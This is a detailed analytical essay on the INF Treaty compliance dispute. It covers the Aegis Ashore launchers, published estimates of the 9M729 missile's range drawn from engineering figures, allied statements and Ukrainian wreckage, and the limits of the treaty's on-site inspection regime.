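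The argument about pilots is the weakest of these. "Unmanned" ordinarily means that nobody is on board, and McKeon himself used the abbreviation UAV, for unmanned aerial vehicle. The argument about launchers is stronger, because a drone on a runway uses neither kind of launcher the treaty recognised. Article VII(4) also measured a new cruise missile's range from "the point of launch to the point of impact", which only makes sense for a vehicle on a one-way flight. The definition Russia relied on was broad enough to cover a weapon the treaty's drafters had not provided for, but the rest of the text points towards missiles.

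### The Mk 41 launchers

The charge Russia pressed hardest concerned Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of the missile defence system on US Navy ships. The United States opened a site in Romania in May 2016 and was building another in Poland. Both were to fire SM-3 interceptors from the Mk 41 vertical launcher. On ships, the Mk 41 also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can fly well beyond 500 km. Russia argued that the United States had therefore placed launchers for banned cruise missiles on land. Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian arms control official, called the Romanian deployment "a massive breach" of the treaty in 2015.

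The interceptors were legal because Article VII(3) exempted missiles developed and tested only to hit objects above the earth's surface. Russia and the United States disagreed about whether the tubes counted as launchers of ground-launched cruise missiles.

The treaty classified cruise missiles by their capability but, under Articles VII(7) and VII(8), classified launchers by how they, or others of their type, had been used. Russia was applying the test for missiles to a launcher. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* rejected the charge because nobody had fired a prohibited missile from an Mk 41 on land while the treaty was in force. The Congressional Research Service also found the Russian reading inconsistent with the treaty's definitions, though "somewhat logical", since a sea-based missile fired from a launcher on land might seem to become a ground-launched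 one.

The United States also made a technical claim, which was easier to attack. In December 2017, the State Department said that the land-based launcher shared some structural parts with the sea-based one but was not the same. It said the sites lacked the software, fire control hardware, support equipment and other infrastructure needed to launch Tomahawks.

Theodore Postol, an American specialist in missile technology and a long-standing critic of US missile defence, called this "simply not true" in *Russia may have violated the INF Treaty* (2019). Drawing on public descriptions of the system, he argued that every missile for the Mk 41 comes in a canister with the same connections, and that the SM-3 and Tomahawk canisters are both 22 feet (6.7 m) long. Electronics in each canister identify the missile to the launcher's computer. Postol compared this to plugging a memory stick into a laptop,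 which needs only the right driver program to read it. Since the sites used unmodified naval electronic and mechanical parts, he saw no reason why they could not quickly take cruise missiles. The Romanian site had 24 tubes, and a visitor could not tell from the outside of a canister which missile it held.

He had another reason to take Russia's suspicion seriously. In his analysis, the sites could not stop the Iranian missiles they were supposedly meant to intercept, because the Aegis radar could not track long-range warheads from far enough away and the interceptors were too slow. A Russian planner might reasonably ask what else the sites were for. That may explain Russian distrust, but it has no bearing on whether the sites broke the treaty.

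The subtitle of Postol's article said that the United States "appears to have done the same" as Russia, but his legal claim was narrower. He argued that the sites would violate the treaty "if equipped with cruise missiles" and raised the possibility of a "preparatory violation", a category that the treaty did not contain. He made a strong case that the two launchers were closely related, but he did not show that the Romanian site had everything it needed to fire a Tomahawk. Yet the American reply described only the equipment at the site on a given day. The Navy already had the missing items on its ships, and Russia worried about how quickly the United States could install them at the site.

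The treaty gave neither side a means of settling this dispute. The Congressional Research Service noted that other arms control agreements had required similar systems with different purposes to have visible differences linked to their function, but the INF Treaty had no such rule for these launchers. The Service suggested that Washington might find it useful to reassure Russia even though it had no legal duty to. The Federation of American Scientists observed that Russia had only an American promise to rely on, but doubted that any openness would have satisfied President Vladimir Putin, who seemed to object to missile defences in Europe as such. Both governments proposed exchanges of visits, but the proposals came to nothing.

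### The American test of August 2019

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a mobile launcher on San Nicolas Island, California. The missile flew more than 500 km and hit its target (Howe 2019, *DOD Conducts Ground-launched Cruise Missile Test*). A Pentagon spokesperson told Janes, a defence publication, that it was a Tomahawk variant fired from an Mk 41 launcher. Versions of the Tomahawk have ranges between 1,250 and 2,500 km (Dahlgren 2019, *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test*).

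The test showed that an Mk 41 on land could fire a Tomahawk to a range the treaty had banned. The test had taken little engineering, since the Pentagon appeared to have bolted the launcher to a trailer. Six months earlier, the Russian Defence Ministry had accused the United States of preparing since 2017 to produce banned missiles. The Federation of American Scientists did not think the speed of the test was evidence of a secret violation, because both the missile and the launcher already existed. The United States had also announced in late 2017 that it was studying such weapons, within the treaty's limits.

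The test did not prove that the Aegis Ashore sites in Romania and Poland could fire a Tomahawk. Common Dreams (2019) reported that Lieutenant Colonel Robert Carver, a Pentagon spokesman, confirmed that the test had used an Mk 41 launcher but said that the system differed from Aegis Ashore, which he said could not fire a Tomahawk. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists thought that the test neither proved nor disproved that Aegis Ashore could do so. The team on San Nicolas Island could have added whatever the European sites lacked.

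The timing also mattered legally, because after 2 August the type of launcher had no legal consequence. If the launch had taken place a month earlier, the United States would have had to show that the tubes in Romania were of a different type from the one on the trailer, or they too would have counted as launchers of banned missiles. In 2020, the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* judged that the United States "probably was not violating the treaty" and that Russia probably was.

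## How far does the 9M729 fly?

Russia gave the range as 480 km, the United States put it well above 500 km, and neither published flight data. Public evidence includes engineering estimates, statements by allied governments and, since 2025, the wreckage of missiles that Russia has fired at Ukraine. This evidence makes it very likely that the missile now in use can fly more than 1,000 km. The evidence is less complete for missiles built before the treaty ended in August 2019.

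### The range equation

A booster, a small rocket that soon drops away, throws a cruise missile off its launcher. After that the missile flies like a small jet aircraft, at a fairly steady speed until its fuel is gone. Engineers estimate how far such an aircraft can go with the Breguet range equation, named after the French aircraft builder Louis Breguet:

range = speed × (lift ÷ drag) × (1 ÷ fuel consumption) × ln(full mass ÷ empty mass)

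- Speed is the cruising speed, about 800 km/h for a missile of this kind.
- Lift divided by drag measures how well the missile glides through the air. At a ratio of 5, one kilogram of engine thrust holds up five kilograms of missile.
- Fuel consumption is the fuel the engine burns each hour for each kilogram of thrust.
- The last term compares the missile's mass with a full tank to its mass with an empty one. The empty mass includes the warhead.

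The formula includes a natural logarithm (ln) because a missile has to carry its own fuel. Extra fuel makes the missile heavier, so doubling the fuel load gives somewhat less than double the range.

Missiles with the same engine, diameter and wings have nearly the same values for the first three terms. Russia said that the 9M729 shared its engine and diameter with the older 9M728, so the disagreement is almost entirely about how much fuel the 9M729 holds. Matveyevsky's claim that the two carried the same fuel load does not settle this, because the older missile's load was also in doubt.

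### Hoffmann's estimate

In August 2025 the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann worked out how much fuel the 9M729 could hold, using dimensions that Russia itself had supplied or at least not disputed. The calculation, in The Insider's *With neighbors like these*, runs as follows:

1. The 9M728 looks much like the 3M14E, the export version of Russia's naval Kalibr missile, which is 6.2 m long without its booster. Adding the 53 cm that Russia gave as the difference makes the 9M729 about 6.73 m long. A graphic from the Russian state outlet Sputnik showed the same length, with a diameter of 51.3 cm.
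2. Hoffmann allowed for the folded wings, which pass through part of the fuel section, and counted a quarter of the air inlet section as fuel space. He then took off 10 per cent for structure, pipes and fuel that the engine cannot reach. This left 0.433 cubic metres, or 433 litres.
3. A dense synthetic fuel, at 0.94 kg per litre, would fill that space with 407 kg.
4. The engine, a TRDD-50 turbofan, gives up to 449 kg of thrust and burns 0.7 kg of fuel per hour for each kilogram. At full thrust it uses 314 kg an hour.
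5. Cruising at 800 km/h probably takes about 60 per cent of full thrust, or 188 kg of fuel an hour.
6. The fuel therefore lasts 2.16 hours, and the missile flies about 1,728 km.

Hoffmann multiplied endurance by speed, and the result agrees with the Breguet equation. In steady flight, thrust equals drag, which here is about 269 kg. If the missile weighs 1,400 kg after dropping its booster and just under 1,000 kg with an empty tank, it averages about 1,200 kg, which gives a lift-to-drag ratio of 4.4. That is low compared with an airliner's ratio of more than 15, as expected for a missile with short wings. The equation then gives a range of 800 × 4.4 ÷ 0.7 × 0.344, or about 1,730 km.

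A separate source supports the engine and fuel figures. Ramshov, Surkov and Bondarenko (2022) wrote *Methodological recommendations on the identification of cruise missiles*, a guide for Ukrainian investigators who identify missiles from their debris. They give the engine 450 kg of thrust and a fuel consumption of 0.71, and they think Russia probably fills the Kalibr with a synthetic fuel of density 0.941 for its longest flights. Using their engine figures lowers the estimated range only to about 1,700 km. The 1,400 kg launch weight used above also comes from this guide, and is the low end of its range for the Kalibr.

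### How much the answer depends on the fuel

Hoffmann's other inputs are guesses of varying quality. The table repeats the calculation with one of them changed at a time.

| Change to Hoffmann's inputs | Fuel (kg) | Range (km) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 407 | 1,730 |
| Ordinary kerosene, at 0.775 kg per litre | 336 | 1,420 |
| The extra 53 cm holds no fuel | 314 | 1,330 |
| Fuel consumption of 1.0 instead of 0.7 | 407 | 1,210 |
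| Full thrust for the whole flight | 407 | 1,040 |
| The 6.73 m includes a booster 1 m long | 232 | 990 |

The fourth row matters because jet engines usually burn more fuel per kilogram of thrust at cruising speed than their catalogue figures. Even if the missile burns kerosene, has a less efficient engine and carries no fuel in its extra length, it still flies about 770 km. The calculated range falls below 500 km, to about 340 km, only if the stated length also includes the booster.

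The length is therefore the doubtful input. According to Janes, Russia gave 53 cm as the difference in length between the two containers, but Hoffmann applied it to the missiles. More importantly, his estimate assumes that the 6.2 m excludes the booster. Ramshov and his co-authors support that assumption, listing the Kalibr at 6.2 to 7.1 m without its booster and 8.09 to 8.2 m with it. They put the 9M729 at 8.09 m with its booster, an estimate that outside analysts reached by comparing the missile with others. If that is right, the 9M729 without its booster is closer to 7 m than to 6.73 m, and Hoffmann's estimate is too low.

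Russia's claim about fuel corresponds to the third row. If all the extra length went to the warhead and guidance, the 9M729 would carry only as much fuel as a 9M728 can hold. It would still fly about 1,330 km, and the 9M728 would fly as far or slightly further. Hoffmann noticed this too and thought the 9M728, which Washington never accused, may also have broken the treaty. Equal fuel loads would make the 9M729 legal only if the 9M728 has a small tank.

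At Hoffmann's rate of fuel consumption, a 480 km flight needs only about 113 kg of fuel, a little over a quarter of what he thought would fit. Hoffmann called a tank of that size "comically small". But Russia has sold a similar missile, the 3M14E, from which he took the length. It is an export model whose range is kept to about 300 km to meet international limits on missile sales. The INF Treaty gave Russia a reason to fit a small tank in the 9M729 too. Hoffmann calculated the range the 9M729 could have had with a full-sized tank, but the treaty counted its range in its standard design.

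But parts of Russia's account are also hard to reconcile. Matveyevsky had said that the new warhead and equipment would not fit without a longer body. By Hoffmann's dimensions, if the 9M728 carried only enough fuel for 490 km, it should have had more than a metre of spare body length, which the engineers could have used first. Perhaps the space was in the wrong place, since a missile needs its weight balanced around its wings, but Russia has not offered that explanation.

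### The family resemblance

Jeffrey Lewis had reached a similar range ten years earlier by comparing four Novator missiles rather than calculating from fuel. In Arms Control Wonk's *Russian Cruise Missiles Revisited* (2015), he used photographs showing that the two short-range missiles, the 9M728 and the 3M14E, were the same in every important respect. The 3M14E was a reduced-range version of the naval 3M14 Kalibr, which Russia had just fired at targets in Syria. Lewis suggested that the 9M728 was likewise a reduced-range version of the 9M729, made to comply with the treaty.

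If the two short-range missiles matched, the two long-range ones probably did too. Russians had described the 3M14's range as 2,000 to 2,500 km, so Lewis expected a similar range for the 9M729, depending on its warhead. He also pointed out that Russian officials had long said they could easily extend the Iskander cruise missile's range beyond 500 km.

Lewis called this a hypothesis and speculation, and few people outside government could have known at the time whether the 9M729 existed in any numbers. Later evidence has supported his hypothesis. Ramshov and his co-authors, who had Kalibr wreckage to study, describe the Kalibr and the Iskander cruise missiles as close modifications of one model. Russia's 2019 display was also consistent with the 9M729 being a longer variant of the 9M728. But Lewis and Hoffmann both reason from the Kalibr, so their arguments are not independent, and a shared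 design does not establish how much fuel Russia put in a particular version.

The most widely quoted range, 2,500 km, should be treated more cautiously than it usually is because it no longer has the support of an official American publication. News reports generally take the figure from a page by the think tank CSIS, *9M729 (SSC-8)*, which cites a 2017 report by the US Air Force's National Air and Space Intelligence Center. According to a footnote on that page, the centre later issued a corrected report without the ground-launched version. The correction does not prove the figure wrong, and the centre may have removed it to protect classified information.

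Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies assessed the range as at least 2,000 km, according to The War Zone's *Russia’s Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025). Hoffmann described his estimate of 1,700 km as conservative. Public estimates run from about 1,700 to 2,500 km, and all assume a fuel tank of normal size.

### What the allies said

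On 4 December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers said the allies had concluded that Russia had developed and fielded a missile, the 9M729, that violated the treaty. They strongly supported the American finding but gave no range or evidence. A joint statement by 29 governments carries political weight, but it adds little to the evidence if most of them relied on American briefings.

The Dutch government had gone further a week earlier. On 27 November its foreign minister, Stef Blok, and defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, wrote to parliament that the Netherlands could "independently confirm" that Russia had developed and was introducing the 9M729, with a range of more than 500 km. In the letter, published as the Dutch government's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2018), they wrote that intelligence "now" confirmed this and that the finding would be the basis of Dutch policy from then on. They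 did not describe the intelligence (The Moscow Times, 2018).

This is better evidence than the NATO statement for two reasons. First, the Netherlands claimed to have its own knowledge. However, allied services share raw intelligence, and a Dutch analyst who studied American tracking data might also have called the conclusion independent. Second, the Dutch government wanted the treaty to survive, and a finding that Russia was cheating made that harder. In the same letter, the ministers promised to keep working to preserve the treaty, in line with a motion from their parliament.

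The ministers gave only a lower bound for the range. That was enough under the treaty, which banned a land-launched missile that could fly 501 km just as it banned one that could fly 2,500 km.

### Combat in Ukraine

The next evidence came from Russia's use of the missile in combat. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed this use for the first time in written remarks that Reuters published on 31 October 2025. A second senior official told the agency that Russia had fired the missile 23 times since August and that Ukraine had recorded two launches in 2022. A military source said that one missile had flown more than 1,200 km on 5 October before hitting its target.

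These statements come from one side in a war. Ukraine was asking Washington for Tomahawk cruise missiles at the time, and could strengthen its case by pointing to a Russian missile that had violated a treaty with the United States. Russia's Defence Ministry did not respond to the agency's questions.

The fragments are partial evidence of the missile's range. Reuters examined images from Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv in western Ukraine, where the strike of 5 October destroyed a home and killed at least four people. Two pieces were marked 9M729, one of them a tube containing cabling. Lewis reviewed the images with other analysts and found the tube, the engine and its panelling consistent with what he expected. Lapaiivka is more than 600 km from Russian territory, so a missile launched from Russia must have flown further than the treaty's lower limit to reach it.

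That inference has one gap. Lapaiivka is only about 200 km from Belarus, and Russia fired missiles at Ukraine from Belarus in 2022. A fragment on the ground cannot show where the flight began, so ruling out a short flight from Belarus depends on Ukraine's account of the launch, which probably came from radar tracking. In November the Ukrainian General Prosecutor's Office repeated that account in writing and said the missile had struck more than 1,200 km from where Russia fired it. The treaty measured a cruise missile's range along its path over the ground, so any turns would have made the distance that counted longer. None of the officials Reuters quoted mentioned Belarus.

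In February 2026 Reuters obtained ten more images from three Ukrainian law enforcement sources. *Images suggest Russia deployed 9M729 in Ukraine* (2026) reported that the pieces came from the Zhytomyr, Lviv, Khmelnytskyi and Vinnytsia regions. Lewis thought the images appeared to show the 9M729, because of both the markings and the likeness to related missiles. Analysts at Janes also thought this highly likely. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken, although one of its reporters saw another fragment stamped 9M729 in person. A source also reported at least four launches on 17 February and others since October.

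The new images strengthened the evidence for the missile's identity much more than the evidence for its range. The cities of Zhytomyr, Khmelnytskyi and Vinnytsia lie within 500 km of the nearest Russian territory, so even a missile with the range Russia claimed might have reached them if launched near the border. Of the four regions, only Lviv requires a longer flight from Russia.

The same is true of the missile that fell on Kyiv on 24 May 2026. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express identified it from footage of debris marked 9M729 on school grounds, according to the news agency UNN's *Russia struck Kyiv on May 24 with a rare 9M729 missile* (2026). Defense Express found the choice odd, because the ordinary 9M728 can reach Kyiv, and suggested that Russia might be running short of 9M728s.

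Some observers thought the 2025 reports settled the argument. William Alberque, an analyst at the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, wrote that there was now "proof" and hoped that arms control experts who had doubted Washington would apologise. The War Zone was more careful, writing at the time that nobody outside knew for certain that Russia was using the missile. The February images removed most of that doubt, but they could not show whether the 9M729 of 2025 was the same missile as the 9M729 of 2018.

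### Whether Russia added fuel after 2019

The flight to Lapaiivka does not by itself show that Matveyevsky's January 2019 statement about the missile's range was false. From 2 August 2019 no treaty stopped Russia from giving the 9M729 a larger fuel tank, so Novator could have extended the missile's range after that date and kept the name.

Russia has altered missiles of this kind. Colonel Oleksandr Zaruba of a Ukrainian military research institute told reporters in June 2026 that Russia had increased the warhead of its air-launched Kh-101 cruise missile from 450 kg to about 800 kg by shrinking the fuel tank, according to LB.ua's *How Russia is modernising the weapons used in attacks on civilians* (2026). That change shortened the range, but it shows that Russian engineers can trade fuel for warhead weight inside an existing body. They could presumably also shrink the warhead to carry more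 fuel.

By Hoffmann's figures, the refit would have to be substantial. A flight of 1,200 km takes about 283 kg of fuel, 170 kg more than a flight of 480 km. The extra fuel would fill nearly a metre of the missile's body. Novator could not easily have made the missile that much longer, because it had to fit the container and the four-missile launcher that Russia displayed in 2019. Deliveries of that launcher to Russian brigades began before 2022, according to UNITED24 Media. The fuel would have had to replace part of the warhead or go into space that the missile already had. In the second case, Russia would have built a missile in the 2010s that could become a banned weapon with a new tank. That would have been legal under the treaty, but the design would probably have been deliberate.

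The age of the missiles would help to decide between the two explanations, but the public evidence is thin and mixed. According to CSIS, Russia had produced fewer than 100 by December 2018. UNN's *GUR* (2025) reported an estimate by Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the GUR, that about 50 remained in November 2025. With 25 launches known by then, the numbers would be consistent with Russia using up missiles built while the treaty was in force. Lewis also thought that Russia might be drawing on its stockpile of longer-range weapons.

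According to the GUR, however, Russian industry could make up to 250 a year. Euromaidan Press' *Production dates on downed Russian weapons* (2026) reported that Russia was firing most of its weapons "straight from the factory", although it kept a reserve of Iskanders. One fragment in the February images carried the serial number 0274. If Novator numbers these missiles in sequence from one, that missile came after the first hundred, and so probably after 2018. A late production date would not prove a new design, and it is unclear whether the numbers run in sequence. Ramshov and his co-authors could read the year and quarter of manufacture from the serial number of a Kh-101, but they describe no such code for the 9M729.

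The two launches in 2022 leave about three years for a refit, which would have been enough time to change the tank. Ramshov and his co-authors included a picture of a 9M729 serial number in their guide that year, which fits the Ukrainian account that Russia had used the missile by then.

The order of events weighs most heavily against the refit theory. American and Dutch officials stated in 2018 that the missile could fly beyond 500 km, seven years before outside observers could see it do so. If they were right, the flight to Lapaiivka needs no further explanation. The refit theory requires that both governments misjudged the missile and that Russia later secretly redesigned it to have the range they had described. This is possible, since Russia had an obvious reason to extend the range once it was free of the treaty limit, but no public evidence of either the error or the redesign has appeared.

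The combat record therefore supports the American charge but does not prove it. It establishes with fair confidence that the 9M729 body can carry enough fuel for a long flight, which rules out the simplest defence, that a missile of this size and type could not fly that far. Hoffmann argued in August 2025, before the first reported strikes of that year, that the technical evidence already put the burden of proof on Russia, and the strikes strengthened that argument. But they do not show how large the fuel tank was when Russia invited the attachés to Kubinka. A fragment with a build date before August 2019 from a missile that had flown over 500 km, or enough of an early fuel tank to measure, would be better evidence of a breach than any number of new long flights.

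## Would inspections after 2001 have settled the matter?

Longer inspections under the same rules would probably not have settled the dispute. The rules kept inspectors out of most of the places where Russia could have built and tested a new cruise missile, and gave them no way to establish its range. A common explanation for the treaty's collapse is that inspections ended too soon, and two criticisms of how they ended are fair. Wolfgang Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, points out that the two governments had no jointly gathered data to turn to when they began accusing each other in 2014. Oliver Meier (2018), in *European Security and the Future of the INF Treaty*, thinks the drafters were wrong to assume that checking could stop once both sides had destroyed their declared missiles.

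### Counting and destroying the missiles

Article XI provided for several kinds of inspection. In the first, between 1 July and 29 August 1988, each side could visit the bases and support sites the other had declared, except missile factories, to check the declared numbers. The United States sent 20 teams of ten inspectors, who made 129 visits in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet teams made 31 visits in the United States and Western Europe. The results generally confirmed the declarations, according to Richter.

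Some teams also measured and weighed the missiles, and later inspectors used these figures as their standard. An inspector who came across a large container in 1995 could compare it with the known dimensions of every banned missile, but no such figures existed for missiles developed later, such as the 9M729.

Teams of up to 20 inspectors then watched the destruction. They first confirmed the type and number of missiles, and could ask to look inside the canisters. At Jelgava in Latvia, where the Soviet Union scrapped its SSC-X-4 cruise missiles, workers had to cut each airframe in two lengthwise, sever the wings and tail, and crush or flatten the front section. The Americans therefore had a chance to examine a Soviet ground-launched cruise missile up close, twenty years before Russia began testing the 9M729. When a base or support site closed, inspectors could visit within 60 days to confirm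 that the missile work there had ended.

### Visits at short notice

Each side could also make surprise visits: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five. The inspection protocol, in the Reagan Library copy, sets out the timetable:

1. The visiting side gave at least 16 hours' notice of its team's landing, without naming the site it wanted to see.
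2. The team named the site between 4 and 24 hours after landing.
3. Within an hour, the host had to stop any missile or launcher covered by the treaty from leaving that site.
4. The host had to bring the team there within nine hours.
5. The team, of up to ten people, had 24 hours to search, or up to 32 if the host agreed.

Inspectors could enter any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile, with some exceptions, and could post watchers at the exits. They carried tape measures, scales and radiation detectors, but only the hosts could operate the cameras. Their report had to be factual. The governments, not the inspectors, decided whether the other side had complied with the treaty.

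After the last missiles were gone in 1991, these visits served only to confirm that former missile sites stayed closed. Some former SS-20 bases now housed the SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile that looked much like the SS-20. Inspectors there could tell the two apart by measuring radiation, since the SS-20 had carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. They also looked inside a random sample of canisters.

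The two sides probably carried out 851 inspections in total up to 2001, although published counts disagree. Meier gives that total and attributes 60 per cent of it, or about 510 inspections, to the United States, while the Acronym Institute attributes all 851 to the United States. According to Richter, the Americans had carried out more than 400 inspections and the Soviets 230 by the end of May 1991, and the quotas for the next ten years allowed each side at most about 125 more. Meier's figures fit those limits. The Acronym Institute's count does not, unless it includes something extra, such as the rotation of staff at the factory gates.

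### The gates of Votkinsk and Magna

Article XI also let each side keep up to 30 resident inspectors outside one of the other's factories. On 2 July 1988 Colonel Douglas Englund arrived with 24 Americans at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 km north-east of Moscow. The same day, Colonel Anatoly Samarin led 21 Soviet inspectors to Magna, a town near Salt Lake City. Both teams could watch the gates around the clock and patrol the perimeter, but neither could enter the plant, according to Joseph Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official American history.

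The job was harder at Votkinsk. The plant had stopped assembling the SS-20 but still assembled the SS-25. The first stages of the two missiles were physically similar, and the second stages differed in length by only 20 cm. The Americans had to make sure that no SS-20 left the plant inside the slightly larger SS-25, as The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* put it. They had two main tools for this:

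- CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could image a missile inside its canister on a railway wagon;
- the right to choose eight canisters a year and have the hosts open them.

Harahan describes the right to open canisters as a deterrent, because the Soviet Union could not know which ones the Americans would pick. At Magna, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, the Soviet inspectors chose scales over an imaging machine. Between 400 and 500 vehicles passed through the fence each week, and the inspectors could stop and measure any above a certain size.

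CargoScan caused a serious quarrel in early 1990. (Richter gives the year as 1989, but places the quarrel after an agreement of December 1989, and the machine took more than a year to install.) In February the Soviet side raised concerns about how the Americans stored the magnetic tapes, how the two sides would run the machine together, and whether the X-rays were safe. In early March it said that three railway wagons carrying missile stages could not go through the scanner because the two sides had not yet agreed that it was ready. The American team had to rely on visual and manual checks.

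US Secretary of State James Baker complained to Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of meetings, the Soviet side agreed to let the scanner start work, and the Americans accepted technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns. Richter records no further problems at the gates.

Having inspectors on site helped because the Americans knew at once which wagons they had been unable to scan. The protocol also gave them an explicit right to image the contents, so the Soviet side could object to the machine's readiness but not to imaging as such, and experts from both governments could work through the objections at the machine. But that dispute was only about procedure, since the two sides agreed about what had happened. In the 9M729 dispute they disagreed about the facts, and no inspector had a right to look at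 the missile. The politics also differed, since in 1990 both governments were negotiating START and wanted inspections to work.

### What the 1987 rules kept out of sight

The United States had proposed on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than thirty years before it got them. On 4 March 1987 it proposed a draft treaty with comprehensive checks. By July the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to some of them, including data exchange, observation of weapons destruction and on-site inspection, according to the *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), a summary of the negotiations and their result.

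The United States at first demanded "anywhere, anytime" inspections of suspect places on either side's territory. The demand carried little risk for Washington while Moscow seemed certain to refuse it. Once Moscow became more willing, American intelligence agencies and weapons makers faced the prospect of Soviet inspectors at their own most secret sites, and the United States narrowed its demand before the signing. It could partly justify the change on technical grounds, because a total ban needs less checking than a limit on numbers. Richter describes the short-notice inspections as possible "anytime, anywhere", but they were allowed only at sites each side had listed.

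The final text of Article XI and the protocol left four large gaps:

- **Missile factories.** Surprise visits could not include them. Monitoring at the gates covered only plants that assembled ballistic missiles with stages like those of the banned ones, or, if a country had no such plant, one former missile factory. A plant that made only cruise missiles did not qualify. Even at Votkinsk, the Americans could inspect only vehicles large and heavy enough to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage.
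- **Undeclared places.** The boundaries of each inspection site were those in the Memorandum of Understanding, the document in which the two sides listed their missiles and facilities. The treaty had no challenge inspections, meaning visits at short notice to places that the host had not declared.
- **Research launch sites.** Article VII(12) exempted them from inspection altogether.
- **Canisters that the host said held a permitted missile.** Inspectors could look at the outside, measure it and use a radiation detector, but they could not weigh or open it.

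The rule about canisters would have mattered most. Russia maintained that the 9M729 was legal, so if inspectors had found a canister, Russia would have declared that it held a permitted missile. The inspectors could then have measured the canister's length and tested for a nuclear warhead, but neither shows how far a missile can fly. They would have learned about as much as the attachés who looked at a closed container at Kubinka in January 2019.

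The canister rule made sense in 1987. Both countries wanted to protect the designs of their many legal missiles, and inspectors were looking for a short list of known weapons. They had the dimensions of each one, so measuring a canister could often show that it held none of them. The rule worked badly for a new missile that its owner declared legal, because inspectors then needed to know what the missile could do.

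### The sites linked to the older cruise missile

The Memorandum of Understanding also shows where inspectors could have gone. Novator had designed the SSC-X-4, the only ground-launched cruise missile the Soviet Union gave up under the treaty, so its sites are the natural place to look for signs of a successor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shorter-Range Missiles, Launchers of Such Missiles and Support Equipment*, a copy of part of the memorandum, links the missile to two places. One was the store at Jelgava, which held 84 missiles and six launchers and was also where they were to be destroyed. The other was the experimental plant of the Kalinin works in Sverdlovsk, which was listed as a launcher factory and as empty. Under missile factories and test ranges, the entry for the SSC-X-4 reads "NONE".

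Someone had plainly built and tested those missiles, but the memorandum lists no factory for them because of how it defined a missile production facility. For cruise missiles, according to the copy of its opening section at the Federation of American Scientists, this meant a place that made "existing types". The treaty used that phrase for a named list of missiles, which did not include the SSC-X-4 because the Soviet Union had never deployed it. The memorandum defined a test range as a place where flight tests "take place", so the Soviet Union may have left one out because the tests had ended. The memorandum does not list any site under Novator's name, although the bureau is based in the same city, now called Yekaterinburg.

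The table shows the listed places with some connection to the SSC-X-4 or the later dispute, and the access that the treaty allowed in the 1990s. The SS-20 entries come from another section of the memorandum, also hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Place | How the memorandum listed it | Access in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Kalinin plant, Sverdlovsk | Launcher factory for the SSC-X-4 | Short-notice visits |
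| Jelgava, Latvia | Store and destruction site for the SSC-X-4 | None, as independent Latvia did not join the treaty |
| Barrikady plant, Volgograd | Launcher factory for the SS-20 and SS-12 | Short-notice visits |
| Kapustin Yar, test range | Test range for the SS-20 and SS-4 | Short-notice visits |
| Kapustin Yar, research launch site | Two launchers for research rockets | None |
| Votkinsk plant | Missile factory for the SS-20, SS-12 and SS-23 | Gates only |

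At Kapustin Yar, access would have depended on where the pad stood. The memorandum's coordinates put the SS-20 test range and the research launch site about 9 km apart. The United States has never published the location of the pad from which it says Russia fired the 9M729 over long distances. An extended right of visit would have let inspectors go there only if the pad lay inside the old SS-20 range, not if it lay at the research site or elsewhere at Kapustin Yar.

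Even at the right pad, inspectors would have found only a fixed launcher on concrete, which Article VII(11) allowed for tests of naval missiles. Russia would have had at least 20 hours between being notified of an inspection and learning which site it would cover, and could have avoided launching anything while a team was in the country. The protocol did not let inspectors ask for a test flight or the records of an earlier one.

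The Barrikady plant shares a name with Titan-Barrikady, or Titan, one of the two companies that the United States later put on an export-control list over the 9M729. Extending the inspections would have let Americans keep visiting the plant, and they might have seen a new launcher there if Russia had assembled it within the boundary listed for inspections. But they were looking for launchers of the old missiles. A further memorandum between the parties, also at the Federation of American Scientists, gives the number of axles as one way to recognise an SS-20 launcher, which had six. Counting axles could show that a truck was not made for the SS-20, but not the range of a new missile on it.

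An American team visited the Kalinin plant in July 1988 and confirmed that production had stopped. According to Richter, the Soviet Union had made the SSC-X-4 itself there, not only its launchers. If American inspectors had still been able to go there in 2008 and had found a 9M729 in its canister, they might have measured a canister much like that of a banned missile. The memorandum gives the SSC-X-4 a length of 8.09 m and a diameter of 0.51 m. Ramshov and his co-authors give the same length for the 9M729 with its booster, and the Sputnik graphic shows almost the same diameter. The match in length may be partly circular, since analysts estimated the length of the 9M729 by comparing it with other missiles.

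The inspectors could then have asked for an explanation, and the protocol required the host to try to give one during the visit. If doubts remained, the team had to record them in its report, with photographs. The United States would have had a documented question to put to the Special Verification Commission three years before US officials concluded, in late 2011, that the missile was ground-launched. It would still not have known the missile's range. Russia could also have prevented the discovery by keeping the work in another building outside the listed boundary.

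### Proposals to show the missile

By 2018 nobody expected the old inspections to return, and arms control specialists were discussing a single visit to examine the 9M729. In January of that year, Steven Pifer of the Brookings Institution proposed that Russia exhibit the missile to American technical experts, under a procedure the two governments would agree on in the Special Verification Commission. The experts would examine the features that determine its range, above all the size of the fuel tank, and the procedure would protect unrelated secrets. In return, Russian experts could visit the missile defence site in Romania, where the Americans would open some of the launch tubes to show that they held interceptors.

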